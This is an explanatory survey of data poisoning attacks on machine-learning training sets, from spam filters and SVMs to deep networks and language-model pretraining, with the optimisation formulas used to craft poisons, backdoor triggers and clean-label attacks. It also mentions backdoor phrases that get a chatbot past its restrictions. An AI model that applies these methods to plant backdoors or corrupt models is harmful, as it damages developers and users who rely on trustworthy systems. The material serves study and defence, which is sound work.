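# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning training sets

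## What data poisoning is and how attacks are described

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the training examples, and the developer trains on them without noticing. The finished model then behaves as the attacker wanted, either in general or only on inputs the attacker cares about. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) terminology for attacks on AI systems. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and also covers poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and large language models.

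### A spam filter that learns from its users' mail

A spam filter provides a simple example of the mechanism. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from examples. In their set-up, an organisation trains the filter on everyone's received mail and retrains it periodically, for instance every week, because both spam and ordinary mail change. Each message in this training set has a label, "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). SpamBayes uses the labels to compute a score for every word. The score is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham messages that contain it. A word found only in spam therefore scores 1, and a word found only in ham scores 0. These scores are the model's parameters, the numbers that are set in training and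 later determine how the filter treats new messages, which are called test inputs.

Suppose an outsider sends the staff a hundred junk messages stuffed with words from their ordinary correspondence. The messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the mail server or falsify any labels. In an invented example, a supplier's name occurred in 45 of 5,000 ham messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, which gave it a score of 0.1. With the new messages, it occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.7. SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, which this calculation omits, but the score still rises and the supplier's real invoices look more like spam.

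SpamBayes gets its parameters by counting, but most learning methods search for theirs using a loss, a function that compares the model's output on an example with the label and returns a larger number the worse the mismatch. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest total loss over the training set, usually plus a penalty on needlessly complicated models. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) explain why this is reasonable in *The security of machine learning*. Developers can't measure the loss on future inputs, so they minimise it on past ones and assume that both come from the same distribution (the "stationarity" assumption). An attacker who can write part of the training set can break that assumption.

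### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

The attacker's position is awkward. They choose some of the data but not the parameters; the victim's training run sets the parameters in response to the data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, therefore write poisoning as a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation:

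$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup P,\ \theta)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim. $D$ is the clean part of the training set, $P$ is the set of poisoned samples, and $D \cup P$ is the two together, which is what the victim actually trains on. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the training loss. "Arg min" means the parameters at which the loss is smallest, so $\theta^{*}(P)$ is the model that comes out of training when the poison is $P$. (The sign $\in$ allows for several equally good minima. In practice the training of a neural network stops near one of many, and the attacker cannot be sure which.)

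The left-hand part describes the attacker, who picks $P$ from the set of allowed poisons $\mathcal{C}$ to maximize the attack objective $A$. $\mathcal{C}$ defines all the restrictions on the attacker: how many samples they can poison, whether they can change labels, and how far an altered image can differ from the original. If the attacker alters an existing sample instead of adding one, $D$ no longer includes the original, and $P$ includes the altered version.

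What $A$ measures depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants to ruin the model, $A$ is the loss on clean inputs held back from training. If the attacker wants particular inputs misclassified, Cinà and colleagues define $A$ as the sum of two losses, which the attacker tries to minimize. The first is the loss on ordinary inputs, which is kept small so that nothing looks wrong. The second is the loss on the chosen inputs, measured against the labels the attacker wants them to get. A backdoor attack uses the same sum, but the chosen inputs all contain a pattern the attacker created.

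Attackers can rarely solve this problem exactly, because in principle they must retrain the model to find out how each change in $P$ affects $A$. Cinà and colleagues judge that the early direct methods require too much computation for deep networks, and several of the later attacks in their survey avoid solving the inner problem in full.

The spam filter is an exception, because the best attack on it follows from how it scores words. Nelson and colleagues represent what the attacker knows about the victim's next legitimate message as a probability for each word, and look for the attack message that most raises its expected spam score. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack doesn't change the scores of other words, and a higher word score never lowers a message's spam score, so adding words never weakens the attack. The best attack for someone who knows nothing about the next message is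 therefore to send the whole dictionary, while an attacker who knows exactly which message to block needs to send only the words in it.

The formula assumes that $P$ reaches the training set. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption, and it is safe enough for a filter that trains on all incoming mail. But a web page has to get past a crawler's selection and a developer's filters. The chance that it ends up in the finished training set is called the inclusion probability, and it needs separate study.

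### Goal, knowledge, capability and stage

Comparing poisoning attacks requires knowing what the attacker wants, knows, and can change, and which stage of training they reach. The survey and the NIST taxonomy agree on most of this, but not independently. Vassilev and colleagues say the survey inspired the NIST taxonomy's classification of poisoning, and Alina Oprea is an author of both.

Attackers' goals fall into three groups. An availability attack, also called indiscriminate poisoning, makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a classifier might read street signs correctly but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a certain mark on it. Unlike other poisoning,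 a backdoor attack also requires someone to get the trigger into the input after training. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the intended behaviour appears.

In older papers, "availability" can have a different meaning. Barreno and colleagues used it for false positives, such as legitimate mail in the spam folder, so they would class an attack that suppresses a single competitor's bid as "targeted availability". Current usage calls it targeted. The list of goals has also grown. Cinà and colleagues allowed for poisoning that violates privacy but knew of no example, whereas the 2025 NIST taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning among the privacy attacks on generative systems. It also adds misuse as a goal, such as using a backdoor phrase to get a chatbot past its restrictions.

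An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the model (its architecture, parameters and training recipe) and the test inputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of these. Few real attackers do, but researchers use this as a worst case for testing defences. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model on similar data, craft the poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues class this as black-box, while Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under gray-box, so these labels are of little use unless the paper also states what the attacker had. Knowledge of the test inputs is easy to overlook, but Cinà and colleagues found it crucial for some attacks. For example, poison built around one photograph should not be expected to work on another photograph of the same kind of object.

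Capability describes which parts of a sample the attacker controls, and in how many samples. A label-flip attack changes only labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the content, and every sample carries the label a human checker would give it. Clean-label attacks suit situations where someone else assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a threat-intelligence platform where anyone can submit malware files and antivirus signatures supply the labels. The attack on SpamBayes is also clean-label, and Nelson and colleagues restrict it further by letting the attacker write the body of each message but not the header.

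Cinà and colleagues classify the training stage as training from scratch, fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model on a smaller dataset) or outsourced training, in which the attacker is the contractor. Language models go through more stages than these. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or agent. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues use as an example, post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. People then compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its answers earn high rewards.

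Anyone with a website has a chance of getting material into the pretraining data. Post-training data comes from people who write or rate answers, so an attacker has to be one of them or tamper with their work, though developers may recruit these contributors in large numbers. If poison enters during pretraining, the behaviour it causes must also survive all the later training on clean data, a property usually called persistence.

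### Attacks and accidents that resemble poisoning

Several other attacks cause similar-looking failures without changing the model's learned parameters. A spammer who misspells words to get past a filter changes only the message. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) class this as evasion in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. The equivalent for images is the adversarial example, a picture with small changes computed to fool a trained model. Prompt injection also happens after training. The attacker puts instructions in text that a language model processes, and the model may follow them because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it receives data and instructions through the same channel. The text may come directly from the user, or from a web page or document that the system opens for the user.

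Retrieval probably causes the most confusion. Many chatbots fetch web pages or company documents when a user asks a question and pass them to the model with the question. A planted page in that store can change the answer, with or without hidden instructions, but only while the system keeps fetching it. Deleting the page ends that effect but does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. The same page can work by both routes, so a chatbot repeating a planted claim is not enough to establish poisoning.

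An attacker can also tamper with a model's parameters directly, for example by offering a doctored model for download. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. The distinction from data poisoning is not always clear, since the survey by Cinà and colleagues includes a dishonest contractor who controls the whole training procedure. A customer who receives only the finished model may be unable to tell how a backdoor got in.

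Accidental label noise is the closest thing to poisoning, since it enters the same training set and acts through the same minimisation. An employee who mistakenly marks a real invoice as spam affects the filter roughly as an attacker would. The difference is partly intent. Zhao and colleagues define poisoning as deliberate, and the NIST taxonomy excludes non-adversarial flaws. The effect can also differ, because an attacker can choose errors that do more damage. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomly flipped labels could do far less damage than the best choice of flips, although finding that best choice exactly is an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

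### Two hard cases

Definitions of poisoning vary a little. The 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines it as the injection of specially crafted points into the training data, while Vassilev and colleagues also count existing samples that the attacker modifies. A poisoned sample can be defined as a training example that an attacker added or altered with the intent of changing what the model learns.

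Biased data counts as poisoning only if someone acted in order to change a model. Suppose a propagandist writes articles for human readers, a crawler collects them, and a language model trained on them picks up the slant. This is biased data, not poisoning. If the propagandist had published the same articles so that crawlers would collect them for training, it would be poisoning, even though the effect on $\theta$ would be identical. A developer who holds the text cannot see the motive, so a defence that inspects only the text has to treat both cases alike. Anyone who accuses, say, a state propaganda network of poisoning therefore needs evidence about intention as well as about the data.

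Some tools are built to let artists subtly alter their own pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong thing. The altered pictures are poisoned samples, even though the artist owns them and has not trespassed, because the alteration is meant to change what a model learns. Zhao and colleagues' wording fits this case poorly because it refers to "malicious" samples, and many people would see the alteration as self-defence. The NIST wording requires only an adversary who inserts or modifies training samples. That seems the better choice for a technical term because it describes the mechanism without judging who is in the right. A visible watermark added to deter human copyists is not poisoning, even if it affects what a model learns, because that is not its purpose.

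### A share or a count

The poison budget is how much of the training data the attacker controls. It can be given as a count, $|P|$, the number of poisoned samples, or as a share of the whole training set, $|P| / |D \cup P|$. For a dataset of known size, either figure can be computed from the other, so a hundred poisoned samples in a training set of ten thousand are 1%. As the dataset grows, an attack that needs a fixed share requires more poisoned samples, while one that needs a fixed count does not. In a training set of a billion documents, 1% is ten million documents, and a hundred documents are one in ten million.

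Only experiments can settle whether an attack's success depends on the share of the training set that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned examples. The answer determines who could plausibly mount an attack. Larger training sets dilute the poison, which offers some protection if the share matters but none if the number does. In the latter case, collecting data from more sources only gives an attacker more ways to insert poisoned examples. Experiments on language models have found that a fixed number can be enough.

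The poisoned share of a training set also means little without its unit. In one of Nelson and colleagues' experiments, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the messages in the training set but nearly 90% of the tokens, because each contained an entire English dictionary. The stage of training matters for a similar reason. A thousand poisoned documents are one in a million in a pretraining corpus of a billion documents, but a tenth of a fine-tuning set of ten thousand examples.

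## Attacks that degrade a model as a whole

The damage a poison budget can do depends on how extreme each poisoned sample may be. For instance, a simple classifier might reduce each example to one number and assign it to the class with the nearer training mean. Class A has 90 training points with a mean of 0 and class B has 100 with a mean of 10, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker then adds ten points at 60, all labelled A. This raises the mean of A to 600/100 = 6 and moves the boundary to 8, so the classifier now labels B examples between 5 and 8 as A.

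Now suppose the developer caps every input at 20. The same ten points raise the mean of A only to 200/100 = 2, and the boundary moves to 6. To push it to 8 under the cap, the attacker would need 39 points. Without a cap, one point at 546 would be enough. In general, $m$ poisoned points at position $c$ raise the mean of A by

$$\frac{m\,c}{90+m}$$

so the attacker can make up for a small budget with distance, unless something limits the distance. Ten points at 200 would even carry the mean of A past that of B, to 20. The boundary would then be at 15 with A on the far side, and the classifier would assign nearly all real A examples to B.

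The cap also clips genuine extreme values, which may be informative. A developer could delete outliers instead, but attackers can craft poisoned points that pass such filters.

### Label flips and the dictionary attack

An attacker who can only flip labels must use existing inputs. In the same example, relabelling ten average B points as A raises the mean of A to 1 and moves the boundary only to 5.5. Random flipping requires no knowledge of the model. Optimised flipping seeks the set of label flips that does the most harm after retraining, although finding the best set is usually impractical. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Xiao and Eckert treated the choice of flips as a problem of maximising classification error, and built an algorithm that searches for effective flips against support vector machines.

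The dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploits the wide range of inputs the filter accepts, since one message can contain a whole vocabulary, and it requires no change to the labels. Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter divert so much legitimate mail that users would have little reason to keep it on. Like the cap at 20, a limit on how many words each message can contribute would force the attacker to send more messages for the same effect.

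### Following the gradient against a support vector machine

In SpamBayes the best attack follows from the scoring rule. Most models react to a new training point in more complicated ways, and the attacker has to calculate the reaction. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this for the support vector machine (SVM) in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin, and accepts a penalty for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Its score for an input $x$ is

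$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training point $i$ (+1 or −1), $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. Each weight lies between 0 and a limit $C$. Points well clear of the margin get a weight of 0 and have no influence on the boundary. Points exactly on the margin get something in between, and points that violate it get $C$.

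The attacker adds one point $x_c$ with a fixed label and wants to know where to put it. They collect a validation set of clean examples and try to maximise the total hinge loss on it:

$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with the attack point included. The loss is zero for examples on the correct side of the margin and grows steadily beyond it, so the attacker can increase it by gradient ascent. This would not work with a count of errors, which changes only in steps.

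Write $g_k = y_k f(x_k) - 1$ for the amount by which example $k$ clears the margin, and $Q_{kj} = y_k y_j K(x_k, x_j)$. If the attack point moves slightly in direction $u$, then by the product rule

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial u} = \sum_{j \in S} Q_{kj}\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u} + y_k \frac{\partial b}{\partial u}$$

where $S$ is the set of points on the margin. The middle term is the direct effect of the attack point's new position. The other two terms describe how the SVM readjusts when it retrains, and the attacker gets them from the conditions that any trained SVM satisfies. Every point in $S$ has $g = 0$, and the weights multiplied by their labels add up to zero. Both conditions must still hold after a tiny move, so their derivatives are zero, which leaves a system of linear equations that the attacker can solve for the changes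 in $\alpha$ and $b$. This works only as long as no point joins or leaves the margin, so the attack takes many small steps and updates the SVM after each.

The search starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped and stops when further steps gain almost nothing. It finds a good local maximum, which may not be the best position. With the linear version of $K$, as in the simpler class-mean example, there is no best position because the loss keeps rising as the point moves away. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to limit the search area, and in a two-dimensional test the attack point ended up in a corner of the permitted box.

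They then tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using SVMs trained on 100 images each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In their example runs, a single attack point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each search started from an ordinary random label flip, and the optimised point did far more damage than the flip alone. The image also changed in an interpretable way, with the 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightening at the bottom until it resembled a 1.

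The single attack point made up about 1% of the 101-point training set. Its effect was striking, but results varied a lot between runs, probably because the samples were so small. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the attack point's label. Biggio and colleagues call this control over labels an important practical limitation. In a spam filter, for example, users assign the labels. The attacker would also have to turn the optimal point back into a real object, which is simple for an image but much harder for an email that the filter represents only as a list of features.

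### Running the training backwards

The SVM derivation relies on the training problem being convex. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the conditions for a trained model determine the solution. Neural network training isn't convex. The calculation also takes too long for neural networks, because the standard method inverts a $p \times p$ matrix for a model with $p$ parameters, which takes time proportional to $p^3$.

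*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) calculates a poisoned point's effect from the sequence of training steps instead of from the finished model. Gradient descent updates the parameters by $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$, where $g_t$ is the slope of the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Each step depends smoothly on the poisoned point, so the attacker can work back from the final validation loss, adding up how much the point influenced each step. Storing all the intermediate parameters would take too much memory, so the method reconstructs them by undoing the updates one by one. Training also doesn't have to finish, and between 60 and 200 steps were enough in the experiments on spam, malware and digits.

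In the spam and malware experiments, the attack added up to 20 poisoned points to training sets of 100. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error of two linear spam classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%. On all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of a linear classifier, while random label flips raised it much less. Poison crafted against one linear model harmed another linear model about as much, but had less effect on the neural network. Poison crafted against the neural network did much less damage to the linear models. Even in these small experiments, then, a surrogate had to resemble the victim's model to some degree.

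### Why deep networks are harder to degrade

Muñoz-González and colleagues also reported a first proof of concept against a convolutional network, the usual design for images, but larger networks proved harder to poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attribute part of this difficulty to the attacks. Many build poisoned points one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset, and label flips seem to have little effect on neural networks. Their attack trains a second network to generate tens of thousands of poisoned points in one pass. It treats the two-level problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one side moves first and takes the other side's best response into account.

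Even this attack did limited damage. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the accuracy of a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST fell from 99.13% to 98.02%. A larger network, ResNet-18, lost 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared the MNIST result with direct tampering, which overwrites the parameters without any poison. Tampering that changed the parameters by half their size reduced accuracy to 73.24%. The poison changed them more, by 0.74 of their size, but reduced accuracy by only about one point. Much worse parameters therefore existed nearby, but training on the poisoned data did not produce them.

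The explanation they propose starts from where training stops. At the end of training the slope of the loss is zero, so the pulls that all the samples exert on the parameters cancel out. If an attacker wants the victim to end up with particular bad parameters $w$, the clean data will pull away from them, and the poison has to pull back just as hard:

$$(1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \lambda\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

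Here $\lambda$ is the poisoned share of the combined training set and each $g$ is an average pull. With least-squares regression, which fits numbers instead of classes, an extreme enough sample can pull as hard as the attacker likes, so any budget is enough. With logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the loss function limits the pull. A sample that only just agrees with $w$ pulls weakly in its favour, and so does one that agrees strongly, because it has almost no loss left. The strongest possible pull along $w$ is about 0.28. If the clean data pull the other way with a strength of 0.028, the attacker needs at least one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, however extreme the poisoned samples are.

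Lu and colleagues call the required ratio a threshold and can compute it without training anything. It applies to one chosen set of parameters, so an attacker with less poisoned data may still reach other, less harmful parameters. Their exact formula covers linear models, but they also tested the idea on deeper networks. There, an attack designed to cancel the clean data's gradient did clearly more damage than earlier attacks, so some of the apparent robustness of deep networks came from weak attacks. Large networks probably also resist poisoning because they have enough parameters to memorise a few odd samples without changing much elsewhere, though this is harder to test.

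### Poisoning a whole dataset to protect it

These limits disappear if the attacker can alter all the data, as with "unlearnable examples". Someone who publishes a photo collection makes a small, barely visible change to every image so that anyone who trains on the collection gets a poor model. The labels stay correct. In the notation of the two-level problem, $D$ is empty and the victim minimises the loss on $P$ alone, so Lu and colleagues treat this setting as the special case $\lambda = 1$.

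A common way to degrade a whole model is to give the training images of each class a faint pattern that is easier to learn than the objects in them. The model relies on the pattern, reaches a low training loss, and then fails on ordinary photos that don't have it. If the training set also contained unaltered photos, the model would still need to learn what the objects look like to classify them. Comparing these results with those of an attack that poisons 3% of the training set is therefore misleading. Lu and colleagues point out that when poisoned samples are added to clean data, some published attacks have a noticeable effect only if the poisoned samples outnumber the clean ones.

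The protection is also easy to remove, because it depends on small details. Adversarial training changes each training image slightly in whatever way most increases the model's loss, so the model learns not to rely on such faint patterns. Saving the images as low-quality JPEGs removes fine detail, and converting them to greyscale removes colour patterns. These simple steps can restore much of the lost accuracy. The trainer can also choose a countermeasure after the images are public, when their owner can no longer change them. Lu and colleagues cite critics who say the technique gives "a false sense of security".

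### General damage to language models

For language models, the usual measure of general quality is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is hesitating between. Lower is better. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much perplexity on clean text rises with the poison rate $\varepsilon$, the poisoned share of training tokens. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and inserted chat-style samples in which a trigger was followed by random characters or by French. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same design, number of training tokens and schedule. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

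$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls. A tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage tenfold if $a = 1$ and a hundredfold if $a = 2$.

Although the samples contain a trigger, Halder and colleagues did not measure whether the backdoor worked, so the law cannot be used to estimate how much poison a backdoor needs. Perplexity is an average over all text, so a model could fail seriously on a few subjects with little change in its score. Since both models in a pair were trained on the same number of tokens, the poisoned one was trained on slightly less clean text, which may explain a small part of the rise.

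Surprisingly, $a$ is generally not a whole number. Standard assumptions predict $a = 2$. If the training loss varies smoothly with the poison rate $\varepsilon$, a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so this move raises the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove this and conclude that a fractional exponent must come from another mechanism.

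Their candidate resembles the cap in the class-mean example. Suppose that much of the useful information is in rare, extreme examples and that the learner cuts off everything beyond a level $\tau$. A higher cut-off loses less of this information, with an error that shrinks as $\tau^{-\beta}$, but it gives the poison more influence, which grows as $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two are equal when $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Each is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and since the loss rises with the square of the error,

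$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

which can take fractional values.

To check the mechanism, they solved a simplified regression model in which a number $q$ describes how rare extreme examples are. In this model, damage scales as a power of the poison rate, and the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if that ratio stays fixed as the poison rate shrinks, and $2 - 2/q$ if data are plentiful. For $q = 2$ these are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold when data are scarce but a hundredfold when they are plentiful. This is because a single poisoned sample can dominate when only a few clean ones inform the same parameter, while many clean samples dilute its effect. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents.

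The link to real language models is looser. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time works like a cut-off, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which the loss changes only slowly. This argument depends on assumptions that they leave for future work to establish. In their account, the exponent $a$ starts near 1, then falls towards 0 for smaller models and rises for larger ones as training goes on. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and the fitted intercept were higher for larger models. A higher intercept means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher exponent means that the damage fades faster at low ones, so the fits don't show that larger models are more or less fragile overall. The poison rates were higher than in most backdoor research, and the theory predicts a different exponent once poison becomes rare enough, so the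 fitted curve is not a safe guide to much lower rates.

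## Attacks on chosen inputs and groups

An availability attack shows up in the developer's own tests because it lowers accuracy on clean data. A targeted attack barely changes that accuracy. If a developer tests a classifier on 10,000 images and an attacker has changed the answer for one of them, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, much less than the usual difference between two training runs. The chosen input probably won't even be in the test set. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that sorts luggage images and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The system performs normally until that bag arrives. The attacker has to choose the bag before training but doesn't need to alter it afterwards, so there is no trigger for a guard to spot.

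### What a clean label requires

The simplest targeted attack adds the target image to the training set with the wrong label. A network large enough to memorise its training data will then predict that label for the image. However, the attacker must control the labels, and anyone who checked them would see the mistake. Clean-label attacks avoid both problems because a human would agree with every label.

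The term "clean-label" only concerns the label. Someone who labels a slightly speckled photo of a dog "dog" is correct, even if the speckles later make a model mistake a certain fish for a dog. The image doesn't have to look untouched, although most attackers would want that too. The labeler also sees each image without the original for comparison.

Most of the studies below use a numerical limit on how much any pixel's value may change, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, as a rough substitute for a human checker. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows images that two well-known attacks produced under looser limits or none. One attack made a cat unrecognisable, and the other covered an aeroplane in heavy noise. A checker might well have rejected both images, so success rates from such images overstate what a clean-label attack can do.

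### Estimating the effect of one training point

An attacker can avoid retraining the model for every candidate poison by estimating how a change to one training point would affect one prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, do this with a technique from robust statistics. Suppose the weight of a training point $z$ in the average loss increases by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. The parameters then shift at the rate

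$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the slope of the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves, so the parameters move further in flat directions than in steep ones. Multiplying by the slope of the loss on a test input gives the influence of $z$ on that one prediction:

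$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would lower the loss on the test input. Deleting $z$ from a training set of $n$ points corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

The estimate is easy to check when the model is the mean of 100 numbers. If the mean is 10 and one of the numbers is 60, the formula predicts that deleting it lowers the mean by 0.5, and the true figure is 0.505. If ten of the numbers are 60, the formula predicts a drop of 5 from deleting all ten, but the mean falls by 5.56. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that the estimate can also be inaccurate for groups of training points in machine-learning models, and add a second-order correction.

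An attacker can use influence to choose the changes to a training image's pixels that most strengthen its push towards the wrong answer. Koh and Liang attacked a dog-or-fish classifier this way, with only the last layer of the network retrained. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) report in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that the attack succeeded 57% of the time.

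### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues got better results on the same task with a simpler method. All but the last layer of a deep network turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features, and the last layer separates the classes with a linear boundary in this feature space. Two images can look completely different to a person and still have almost the same features. The attacker takes a target $t$, such as a fish, and a harmless base image $b$, such as a dog, and looks for the poisoned image

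$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term draws the poison towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the feature distance and a correction that pulls the pixels back towards the dog's.

The result looks like a dog, so the checker labels it "dog". Its features put it among the fish, so the boundary has to rotate during training to bring it over to the dog side. The target fish has nearly the same features and usually ends up on the dog side as well. (Filters that compare each sample with its nearest neighbours in feature space look for this situation, a "dog" surrounded by fish.)

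The attacker doesn't need the training data but does need $f$. This is plausible in transfer learning, where developers take a public pretrained network and retrain only its last layer on their own images. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack in this setting on InceptionV3, a public image classifier, using 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image per attack. They repeated the attack for 1,099 different targets, and it succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. The conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison exactly. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success isn't generally possible in transfer learning.

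A single poisoned sample stops working when all the layers retrain, because the early layers adjust until the poison's features resemble a dog's again and the decision boundary hardly moves. To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned samples made from different base images. They overlaid each with a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, so that training couldn't easily separate the poisoned samples from the target. Around 60% of the attacks then succeeded in getting a bird classified as a dog. In a second test, with aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% for random aeroplanes and 70% for those the clean model classified with the least confidence.

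Even that network started from pretrained weights. When the victim trains from scratch, the features the attacker would have to collide with don't exist yet. Geiping and colleagues tried the feature-collision objective on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned samples, or 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 1.25% of the time.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision is also fragile in transfer learning if the attacker doesn't know which network the victim uses, because a poison that sits next to the target in one feature space may be far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surround the target with several poisoned samples. If a linear classifier puts all of them on the same side of its boundary, it must put every point between them on that side too.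 The shape they enclose is called a convex polytope. The attacker searches for poisoned images $x_1,\dots,x_J$ and weights $c_1,\dots,c_J$ that minimise

$$\frac{\big\|f(t)-\sum_j c_j f(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f(t)\|^2} \qquad \text{with } c_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j c_j = 1$$

The target only has to be some weighted average of the poisoned samples, which is easier to achieve than a collision with each of them. The attacker can also impose this condition in several surrogate models at once and hope that it holds in the victim's model.

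Because the weights are free to vary, the search can stop with the target near the edge of the polytope, where a small shift in its features puts it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) instead places the target near the centre by setting every weight to $1/J$. This raised the success rate by 26.75% over the best earlier attack when all layers of a pretrained network were retrained, and it ran 12 times faster. Crafting the poison from several photographs of the same object also improved success on new photographs of that object by over 16%, without any extra poisoned samples. For a physical target, this may matter more than the speed, since an attacker will rarely know which picture the camera will take.

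### Matching gradients

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It returned to the two-level problem and approximated the victim's response by simulating a few training steps after each change to the poison. Averaging over many partly trained networks makes the poison more general but takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that an attack with 24 networks requires about as much as 8,900 passes through the training data.

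Their own method needs only one trained network and no simulated training. Let $g_t$ be the gradient (the slope with respect to the parameters) of the loss on the target, measured against the label the attacker wants. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's training loss. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the target by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_t \cdot g$$

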